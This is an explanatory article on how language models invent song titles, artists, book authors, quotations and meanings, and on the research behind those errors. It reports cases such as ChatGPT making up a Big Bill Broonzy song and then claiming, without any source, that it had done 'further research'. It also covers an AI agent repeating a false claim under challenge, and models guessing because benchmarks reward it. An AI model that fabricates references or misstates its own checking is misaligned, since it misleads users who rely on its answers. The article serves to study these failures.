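# Invented song titles, artists and meanings in language models' explanations, and how the decoding method changes them

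## What a false reference to a song or book consists of

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text that a user supplies. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, to recommend songs, explain lyrics, identify books and trace sayings. Some of the answers contain false references, in which the model names a work that doesn't exist, credits a real work to the wrong person, makes up a quotation or an origin, or gives a meaning that has no basis in the work. False references read as smoothly as the true sentences around them, so a reader who doesn't already know the work will find it hard to spot them without checking another source.

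Michael Lev's *How ChatGPT lied to me* (2023) describes an early case. Lev asked ChatGPT for pop songs about supply chains for a newsletter column. Most of the suggestions were about related themes such as factories and organised labour, so Lev asked specifically for songs about delivering packages. ChatGPT offered "Package Delivery Blues" by Big Bill Broonzy, a "classic blues song" about a delivery driver who struggles to make ends meet and feels weighed down by the job. Broonzy was a real and famous bluesman, active from the 1920s to the 1950s, but Lev could not find the song on Spotify or through Google. Thinking it might be one of Broonzy's lesser-known songs, Lev searched discographies, including lists of all Broonzy's 78 rpm singles and B-sides, then tried Google again. Lev had gone to a library to keep looking before suspecting that ChatGPT had made the song up, and even then the description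 seemed too specific to dismiss.

Lev finally told ChatGPT that no evidence of the song had turned up, and asked for proof. ChatGPT apologized and said that "upon further research" it had found no evidence that Broonzy recorded such a song. This withdrawal adds almost nothing to Lev's own search, because it cites no source and repeats what Lev had just asserted. The real evidence against "Package Delivery Blues" is the discographies. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim when challenged. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes how ScottAI, a reference agent built at Carnegie Mellon University, wrongly told a user that the library offered an audiobook streaming service, and repeated the claim when the user questioned it. ScottAI had relied on a 2019 news article, so the error came from an outdated source and not an invention.

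### The parts of an explanation

ChatGPT's short answer contained three claims: that a song of this title exists, that Broonzy recorded it, and that it tells a driver's story. Longer explanations usually also include a date or an origin and a few quoted lines. Each part can be false while the others are true, and checking each one requires different records.

| Part | What makes it false | What could settle it |
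|---|---|---|
| Title | No work of that name exists | Discographies, library catalogues, copyright registers |
| Artist or author | Someone else wrote or recorded the work | Record labels, session logs, title pages |
| Date or origin | The work appeared at another time or place, or has another source | Session dates, first editions, dated newspapers |
| Quoted words | The words are not in the work, or the person never said them | The recording, the printed text, the interview itself |
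| Meaning | Nothing in the work or its history supports it | The complete work, and statements by its makers |

It is easier to confirm that a song or book exists than to show that it doesn't. DAHR's *Big Bill Broonzy*, an entry in the Discography of American Historical Recordings at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists 631 recordings with their dates, performers and master numbers. A match there would prove that a song exists, but the lack of one only makes its existence less likely, because a discography can have gaps. Recent books are better documented. In May 2025 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list of 15 books. *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that nine of them had no publication record.

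Attribution, the claim that a given person wrote, recorded or made a work, often combines several claims. Many of the sides that DAHR lists under Broonzy's name are other people's records. On "Early in the Morning", from June 1934, B. Gillum is the main performer and Broonzy plays guitar. The reading list credited Brit Bennett with a novel called *Hurricane Season*, about family tensions as a storm approaches. There is a real *Hurricane Season*, by Fernanda Melchor, as Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For* pointed out. Anyone counting errors has to decide whether this is a real title with the wrong author or an invented book whose title happened to be taken.

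Sources sometimes conflict about who wrote a song. The first single of the blues standard "Key to the Highway" credits the pianist Charlie Segar. Jazz Gillum, who recorded it later the same year, said in one interview that he had written it alone and in another that Big Bill Broonzy was the real author. An answer that names one of the three without mentioning the dispute is overconfident, but nobody can show that it is false.

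A reference can have the right title and author but the wrong date or contents. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a 2018 paper that Illingworth had written with a co-author. The summary dated the paper to 2019 and described it as proof that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It did not examine memory or contain the 27% figure.

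Quoted words should be the easiest part to check, since they are either in the source or not, but in practice people skip the comparison. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports 26 faulty quotations in the author's own book, after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. An editor can improve a sentence repeatedly without checking its quotation against the source.

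### Facts and readings

Title, artist, date and quoted words are matters of fact. Meaning is only partly so, and not every doubtful interpretation is an error. For example, Little Walter was not the first to record "Key to the Highway", since his hit version dates from 1958 and Segar recorded the song in Chicago on February 23, 1940. But listeners can reasonably disagree about whether the song celebrates the freedom of the road or mourns a love affair. The lyrics support either reading, because the singer is leaving a lover and would sooner run than walk, but asks for one more kiss before going.

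A meaning is a false reference when it has no such basis, for example if a model explained "Key to the Highway" as a protest against road tolls. Interpretations also tend to include factual claims. "The song is about leaving" can be supported by the lyrics alone, but "Broonzy wrote it after a divorce" is a claim about his life and needs a source such as a letter or an interview. A work that does not exist has nothing to interpret, so ChatGPT's account of the driver's troubles is invented along with the title.

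### Why an invented title is believable

Lev already knew the name Big Bill Broonzy, and a reader who looks up the artist first will find a real musician, which is reassuring. An invented title is also hard to spot among Broonzy's songs. He copyrighted more than 300, according to DAHR, and with real titles like "Starvation Blues", "Hungry Man Blues", "Milk Cow Blues" and "Bad Luck Blues", "Package Delivery Blues" hardly stands out. The subject is plausible too, since his songs drew on the move from country to city, and in 1939 he recorded "Too Many Drivers", in which the car is a double entendre for a woman. We can't tell from the exchange whether that record influenced ChatGPT's answer.

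A false reference can also include a plot. When a person gives this kind of detail, it is fair evidence of knowledge, because someone who can retell a song's story has usually heard the song, and inventing a story takes effort and risks embarrassment. A language model can produce a story for an invented title as readily as for a real one, so the detail loses most of its value as evidence, but readers still treat it as they would a person's. The 2025 reading list also gave plots to invented books. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* gives the example of *The Rainmakers*, a novel Percival Everett never wrote, set in a near-future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. The person who generated the list told 404 Media, in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, that the mistake was "so obvious",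 but it had reached print in two large newspapers. Illingworth similarly observes that a figure like the 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

### How a model writes

A language model produces such a sentence the same way it produces any other. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the basic task as predicting the next word from the words before it, as autocomplete on a phone does. Current models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes the text so far, meaning the user's question and any part of the answer already written, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A rule called the decoder then picks one token, for instance by taking the most likely one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

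The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the answer so far ends with "Package Delivery Blues" by, and the model gives "Big" a probability of 0.20, "Muddy" 0.15 and "Robert" 0.10, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The decoder picks "Big". Now "Bill" has a probability of 0.60, ahead of "Joe" and "Mama", and after "Big Bill", the token "Broonzy" has 0.98. When the model began the name, the full name had a probability of 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.98, or about 12%, but the reader sees only the finished name. The final 0.98 reflects how a name that starts with "Big Bill" usually continues in writing about the blues, so it is no evidence about the song.

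Prediction of this kind can still yield true statements, because facts produce regular patterns in text. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence that ends with the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would be a fluent ending, but a model needs some knowledge of history to rank "1776" above it. When a song does not exist, the model has no such fact to learn and relies on broader patterns, such as titles ending in "Blues" appearing with the names of blues singers, or a title about deliveries appearing with a story about a driver. Unless the developer has attached a search tool, the model does not check a discography.

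### The word "confabulation"

These errors are usually called "hallucinations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for incorrect details that a patient produces without recognising them as incorrect. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer this word but add two limits. The model resembles the patient in behaviour, since both fill a gap with something plausible, but not in mechanism. And a model that repeats an error from its training text is misinformed rather than confabulating. A model that credits Smokey Hogg with writing "Too Many Drivers" may be misinformed in this way, because the record company listed him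 as the songwriter when he recorded the song in 1947.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses "confabulation" more loosely. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to any false content presented confidently, and also to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a confabulation must recur when the user asks again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, reserves the term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given the same question about the target of a cancer drug, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues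 (2026) use almost the opposite definition, a confident error that survives every rewording of the question and every decoder setting they try. If any rewording or setting produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah.

Either definition would partly settle in advance what a change of decoder can do. Kim and colleagues' test doesn't count an error as a confabulation if any decoder setting corrects it, so by definition no setting could correct a confabulation. The *Nature* paper's test would exclude a false title that the model gave in every sample. Here, therefore, confabulation means a fluent false statement that a model produces where it lacks the knowledge, whether or not the statement recurs. A false reference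 is a confabulation about a creative work. "Hallucination" remains the wider, everyday word, which also covers misinformed answers and failures of reasoning.

The condition about knowledge is easy to apply to "Package Delivery Blues", because no such song exists. It is harder to apply when the song is real and the singer is wrong, because the model may know the right name and give it when the question is worded differently. We cannot tell from a single wrong answer whether the model knows the name. Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases and found that their labels became stable after about ten. As far as the published account shows, Lev asked for the song only once.

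## How a model recognises a work, and why it guesses when it does not

Researchers can test what a model has learned by asking it the same question repeatedly, or by examining the calculations behind its answer. The model converts each token in the question into a long list of numbers, and a series of stages called layers updates each list with information from the rest of the text. If the model processes familiar and unfamiliar names differently, these lists should differ before the answer begins.

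In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a difference in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The researchers took 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free, volunteer-run database, along with 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 7,487 basketball players. For each song, they had the model complete short prompts about the artist, album, year and genre. They labelled a song "known" if the model got at least two of these facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can correctly guess facts about a song it doesn't know, or know a song but miss these particular facts.

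### Signals for known and unknown names

A model's internal lists are hard to read directly, because each number plays a part in representing many different things. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite each list as a sum of a few ingredients from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of numbers called a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x badly and for every strength that isn't zero, so it learns to use few directions at a time. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name.

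The researchers recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name. They scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. For example, a direction active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They then ranked the directions by their lowest score across songs, films, cities and players, so that a direction that only worked for players would not rank highly. The highest-ranked directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one direction responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". The same two directions separated the film *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", and Michael Jordan from "Michael Joordan".

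"Turquoise Submarine" is also an unlikely phrase, so the second direction might have been responding to surprising words. Ferrando and colleagues compared both signals with the probability the model gave each token in ordinary web text. The correlations were below 0.07 in both Gemma models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which makes this explanation unlikely.

On 283 song titles from after the models' training, the "unknown" signal was active for 53% in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama, while the "known" signal was active for 6%, 22% and 13%. The "unknown" signal was active more often, as expected, but it still missed between about a quarter and nearly half of the titles. Some of them may have appeared in the training text, perhaps because an older song had the same name. Even so, this signal alone would often fail to show that a song was new to the model.

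### From the signal to the answer

To test whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added one direction at a time to the model's internal list and let it continue. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Normally, the model answered some and refused others. Strengthening the "unknown" signal raised refusals to nearly 100% for songs, films, cities and players, and could make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

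Results for the "known" signal were weaker. The model refused to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the "known" signal was strengthened. Over the 100 questions, however, strengthening the signal lowered refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't lower them at all. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the model's own internal list. In one series of tests, on a player called Leo Barnhorst, moderately strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model admit it didn't know instead of inventing a birthplace. At much higher strengths, the model changed his name to Barnhart and called him a soccer player, and some answers began with stray fragments of text.

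The signals seem to work partly through attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Early attention units gather the words of a title into its last token. Later units copy facts about the song from that token to the position just before the answer. For the song "Boombastic", two later units promoted words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae". The later units attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" signal reduced their attention even when the song was known, so less information about it reached the answer. This effect was less clear in the larger Gemma model. There, the strongest "unknown" direction had a larger effect than a random direction in only one of ten comparisons, though the second strongest did in nine.

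These experiments used fairly small models and short prompts about one fact at a time. A request to explain a song is more open and requires several sentences after the title. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) extends the evidence to a commercial chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, though still with short questions. By default, a group of internal features in Claude makes it respond that it lacks information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this response. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so Claude declines to answer which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated these "known answer" features, Claude answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

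### A familiar artist and an unknown title

A familiar name may switch off refusal even when the model lacks the answer. Anthropic reports that this sometimes happens without researchers intervening. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude once named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse.

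A question such as "What is Big Bill Broonzy's 'Package Delivery Blues' about?" pairs a famous name with an unknown title. The name could suppress refusal in the same way, and the model would then have to supply a story. This is an inference from the Karpathy case, since neither Anthropic nor Ferrando and colleagues measured how often a famous artist's name causes a model to accept a false title. One of Ferrando and colleagues' examples suggests otherwise. Their prompt described "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles song, and the "unknown" signal was active despite the band's fame. A model can evidently detect an unfamiliar title next to a familiar artist, but the example doesn't show whether it would then refuse.

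Lev's exchange with ChatGPT is different again, because Lev asked only for songs about delivering packages. The question contained no title or artist to recognise, and ChatGPT supplied both.

Errors about famous people can also be harder to detect from the model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer came from something the model associated with the name. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, because the two names often occur together. If the change was small, the model had relied little on the name when it produced the answer.

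When Llama was asked about the least popular subjects, 94% of its answers were gap-filling errors and 1% were association errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so association accounted for almost three in ten errors. Existing detectors that use the model's internal state or its confidence scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating gap-filling errors from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for association errors. Training the model to refuse worked for 82% of gap-filling errors but 33% of association errors.

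The researchers sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention to the name, so it isn't surprising that errors of association resemble correct answers in that respect. But they also resembled correct answers in how strongly the model represented the subject in its early layers, which the researchers did not use to sort them. If a model credits Broonzy with a song he never recorded because it associates him with the blues, that is probably an error of association.

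*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It reports that, before a model writes its answer, internal signals separate facts it will recall from facts it has "forgotten", and that these signals exist for single facts as well as whole names. That would help with a song whose title the model recognises but whose writer it can't recall. The two findings may be compatible, because about 84% of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were gap-filling errors, and a signal that caught only those would still perform well on average.

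### Rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages of training lead a model to produce a name even when it has no basis for one. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it into an assistant.

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of judging whether statements are true. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones. Any language model can be used to judge them by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

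A model can judge correctness easily when there is a pattern to learn. It rarely misspells words, because spelling is regular and common words appear constantly. Other facts are arbitrary. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, and the title "Key to the Highway" doesn't point to Charlie Segar. A title may narrow the choice by suggesting a genre, but beyond that the model depends on the fact having appeared in its training text.

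The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it altogether. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the reasoning is that if many items have turned up just once, many others probably haven't turned up yet. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model straight out of pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result includes some corrections and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

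error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, is one measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the facts. In a hypothetical example, a model is trained on 100 million statements about who recorded which song, s is 20%, and every title has at least 100 wrong artists. The second term is then 2 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 16.5%, less δ.

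To illustrate the problem, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's 2001 dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles. All three titles suited the field, but they were wrong, and so were the years the chatbots gave.

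A model may still have stored a rare fact, however. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes the facts a model has stored from those it can recall when asked, and finds that large models store many rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Smaller models such as Gemma3-4B fail to store facts much more often. This weakens the common view that models fail on obscure subjects because they lack capacity, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Kalai and colleagues use the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many never appear there, and a model cannot recall facts that were missing from its training data.

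### Tests that reward guessing

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no factual errors, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because developers want high scores on standard tests, most of which give no credit for answering "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for it and one gave only partial credit.

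Suppose a model's best guess at an artist has a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the expected score for guessing is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Abstaining earns zero, so the model should guess, and it should do so however small its chance. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

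p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most current tests) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but the formula yields 3.) With any of these penalties, the model does better by saying it doesn't know the artist.

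Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can avoid false statements, in reply to the objection that such statements are inevitable and so no scoring rule can help. They point out that it would be easy to build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". Their theorem does not cover this system, because it applies to models whose probabilities match the training text, and a system that abstains so often would not match it. They are right, but the system would be no use to someone asking about a song outside its list. Other theoretical work they cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

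The proof by Kalai and colleagues covers any model that learns to match the distribution of its training text, even one that doesn't write one word at a time. It therefore doesn't depend on a model having to finish a sentence it has begun, such as "The song was recorded by". They also think that search tools leave the incentive to guess in place, because a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

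They concede that real answers aren't always simply right, wrong or "I don't know". A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or respond with a question. This matters for explanations of songs, where a model might be able to identify the artist but not the song's origin. A good answer would name the artist and say "I don't know" about the origin. Their framework counts any answer containing a falsehood as an error, though they suggest that degrees of error would suit long answers better.

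The argument about incentives has less support than the one about rare facts. It rests on the scoring rules of existing tests and the assumption that developers optimise for them, not on an experiment that changed the scoring and measured whether models guessed less. Refusal training changes behaviour, as Claude's response to the name Michael Batkin shows, so current tests can't be the only influence on developers.

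### Recall depends on the direction of the question

A model that has learned who made a work may also fail to name the person if the training text put the person before the work. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on invented facts. They stated 30 with the work first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and 30 with the person first, and included 30 paraphrases of each. When asked questions such as "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the work first, and never if they had put the person first.

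In the second case the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. A decoder uses only the model's probabilities, so it would not have favoured the right composer. The failure concerns facts learned in training, and the model can easily reverse a sentence that is in the user's prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified the parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. They treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text. Fame could also explain part of the gap, since the harder question starts from the less famous name.

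*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with a song. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both correctly gave the line of the US national anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But when asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", neither gave the line about the flag. GPT-4 gave the line about the rockets' red glare, which is one line too early, and Llama 2 gave the last line of the verse.

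Common facts usually appear in both directions in a large body of text, while a rare fact may appear only once, and so in only one direction. This could particularly affect obscure songs. A discography lists titles under an artist's name, and a lyrics page usually prints the title above the words. A model that learned a song only from such pages might include it in a list of the artist's work but fail to name the artist when given the title, or the title when given a line of the lyrics.

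That is an inference, but Golovneva and colleagues ran a similar test with biographies of invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, and a model with standard training never recovered the full name from the details that followed. They then trained models on each text twice, the second time in reverse order but with names kept intact. Accuracy rose to 99% when the model had all six details, but stayed at about zero when it had only the date of birth. A single line of a lyric may likewise be too little to identify a song. Reverse training helped less with real celebrities. Given the name of a parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model found the child within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, up from 3.9% with standard training.

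*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) looked for the cause of these failures, using artificial facts to separate word order from meaning. It concludes that models understand inverse relations, and that the failures come from the word order of the facts in training. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that a model doesn't connect its representation of something as the subject of a sentence with its representation of the same thing as an answer. For a song, the model's representation of the title in "'Abyssal Melodies' is by…" would then have too little in common with its representation of the title as the answer to "Uriah Hawthorne composed…".

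*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversal curse extends to any relation with a valid inverse, so it covers "recorded" and "was recorded by" as well as statements with "is". But a reversed question may have correct answers other than the one in the original fact. Jazz Gillum recorded "Key to the Highway", but so did Segar and Little Walter, so a model that names one of them when asked who recorded it has not shown a reversal failure.

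Models do much better when they only have to recognise the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested questions in both directions and found that models had trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when the questions were multiple choice. A model that can't name the composer of an obscure song may therefore still pick the right person from a short list.

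## How often titles and artists are wrong

In *SongSage*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the lyrics of songs from NetEase Music, a Chinese streaming service, and asked it for the singer's name. Across 10,000 samples, GPT-4o gave exactly the right name 9.65% of the time and a partly matching one 1.80% of the time.

Guo and colleagues do not separate wrong names from refusals or from correct names in a different spelling, so GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may not have made up a singer in all of the other 89% of cases. A singer on a Chinese service may have one name in Chinese characters and another in Latin letters, so spelling could matter here. GPT-4o got 76.1% on ZIQI-Eval, a test with more than 14,000 questions about music, so a general lack of musical knowledge doesn't explain the low score.

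Guo and colleagues trained SongSage, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the lyrics of 1.8 million songs from NetEase Music and then on examples of this task. Even after that training, it named the singer exactly in only 21.55% of cases. Its score fell to 18.45% after a last stage, in which the researchers trained it to prefer a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's. For English songs the stronger model was GPT-4o, which had named fewer than one singer in ten, so this stage may have taught SongSage some false names.

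The same study has a test for titles, but it can't show how often models invent them, because the instruction is to "create a song title" from the lyrics and a new title is a legitimate answer. GPT-4o scored 16.3 out of 100 for overlap with the real titles, and SongSage scored 56.37. In another task, models tell the story behind a song, including what inspired it, from the lyrics alone. GPT-4o graded these stories for creativity, fluency, relevance and emotional expression, but not for truth.

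### Authors with little written about them

A test of attribution is more informative if it counts refusals separately. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) did this with books in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They took the ten most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, in March 2024 and cut them into 400-word passages. Three open models, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA 2 13B, had to name the author of each passage. People then checked 162 of each model's answers per book, or all 67 for Ibsen's short play *A Doll's House*.

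The researchers scored the answers with a measure of their own, the Simple Hallucination Index (SHI):

SHI = i / (c + i + u)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers, and u the number of "unknown" answers, in which the model gives no name or says it is unsure. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst score. Unknown answers count toward the total but not as errors.

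| Book | Mentions in Wikipedia | Downloads in the month | Mixtral: correct | Mixtral: SHI | Gemma: SHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ferdinand Count Fathom* (Smollett) | 6 | 39,848 | 14% | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| *Roderick Random* (Smollett) | 30 | 38,561 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| *Humphry Clinker* (Smollett) | 46 | 38,788 | 29% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| *Tom Jones* (Fielding) | 128 | 37,986 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
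| *Middlemarch* (Eliot) | 362 | 50,920 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| *A Doll's House* (Ibsen) | 939 | 29,637 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* (Austen) | 1,588 | 77,172 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| *Crime and Punishment* (Dostoevsky) | 2,214 | 23,269 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| *Moby Dick* (Melville) | 2,400 | 69,342 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| *Great Expectations* (Dickens) | 2,489 | 19,251 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.29 |

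The models were by far the least accurate on Tobias Smollett, an 18th-century Scottish novelist. Mixtral named the right author for at least 90% of the passages from every other book, but for no more than 29% of those from any of Smollett's. LLaMA 2 named Smollett seven times in 486 passages, and Gemma never did.

For *Ferdinand Count Fathom*, which model looks better depends on whether refusals count as errors. Gemma gave no correct answers, 41 wrong ones and 121 unknown ones, so its SHI is 41/162, or 0.25. Mixtral gave 23 correct answers, 134 wrong ones and 5 unknown ones, for an SHI of 0.83. If every answer that isn't correct counts as an error, Mixtral looks better, with an error rate of 86% against Gemma's 100%. Mixtral did identify the author more often, but it also gave more than three times as many false names.

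Adewumi and colleagues offer weak support for the index when they point out that it falls as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.9996 for Mixtral. Mixtral left only about two passages per book unanswered, so its SHI is almost exactly one minus its accuracy, and a strong negative correlation was almost inevitable. The index is useful when it differs from one minus accuracy, as it does for Gemma.

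Accuracy rose with the number of times Wikipedia mentioned a book, with correlations of 0.86 for Gemma, 0.82 for LLaMA 2 and 0.68 for Mixtral, but it had no meaningful relationship with downloads. Smollett's three novels each had more downloads that month than *Crime and Punishment* or *Great Expectations*, but fewer than 50 Wikipedia mentions. This fits the account of rare facts, since a model learns who wrote a book from text about it, regardless of how many people are reading it. But ten books are a small sample, and three of them are by Smollett, so something about his prose could also have contributed.

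The models' wrong answers were spread across many names. The ten books have eight authors between them, but Mixtral's answers included 100 different people, Gemma's included 89 and LLaMA 2's included 80. LLaMA 2 attributed one passage to Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*.

The scoring also doesn't penalize false details given alongside a correct name. Adewumi and colleagues print an answer from LLaMA 2 that correctly identifies Dostoevsky and *Crime and Punishment* but places the passage in a chapter called "The Pro and the Contra". The chapters of *Crime and Punishment* have no titles, and "Pro and Contra" is the name of a part of *The Brothers Karamazov*, another of Dostoevsky's novels. The answer counts as correct because only the author is scored, but the chapter reference would be an error in an explanation of the book.

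### Songs in other languages

*Beyond English* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models reproduce copyrighted lyrics, and in doing so measured how much of a recited lyric is invented. The study compares languages, and there is no similar test of famous singers against obscure ones. The researchers chose well-known songs in English, French, Chinese and Korean, released between 1930 and 2012. They gave the model each song's title and singer and asked for the lyrics, so it didn't have to identify the song. They set the temperature to 0, which in effect means greedy decoding.

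GPT-4o then compared each recitation with the real lyrics and calculated the share of lines that did not belong to the song. In one example, a model's version of John Lennon's "Imagine" changed "heaven" to "hell" in the first line and added an invented line, so two of the six lines were wrong and the score was 33%. The researchers left out answers in which the model declined to give lyrics.

| Language of the song | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 | Llama 3 70B |
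|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| French | 25% | 41% | 76% |
| Chinese | 75% | 35% | 89% |
| Korean | 97% | 86% | 79% |

All three models invented the least in English, and at least 79% of what they gave as Korean lyrics was false. For one Korean song, a model alternated between two lines, neither of which was in the original.

Gemini's figures are the easiest to compare, because it never refused a request for a French, Chinese or Korean song. GPT-3.5 refused at least 90% of the requests for English songs in every prompt language. With 50 English songs and four prompt languages, its 22% comes from about ten answers at most. The refusals are also weak evidence of what the model had learned, since developers train models to withhold copyrighted lyrics that they could recite.

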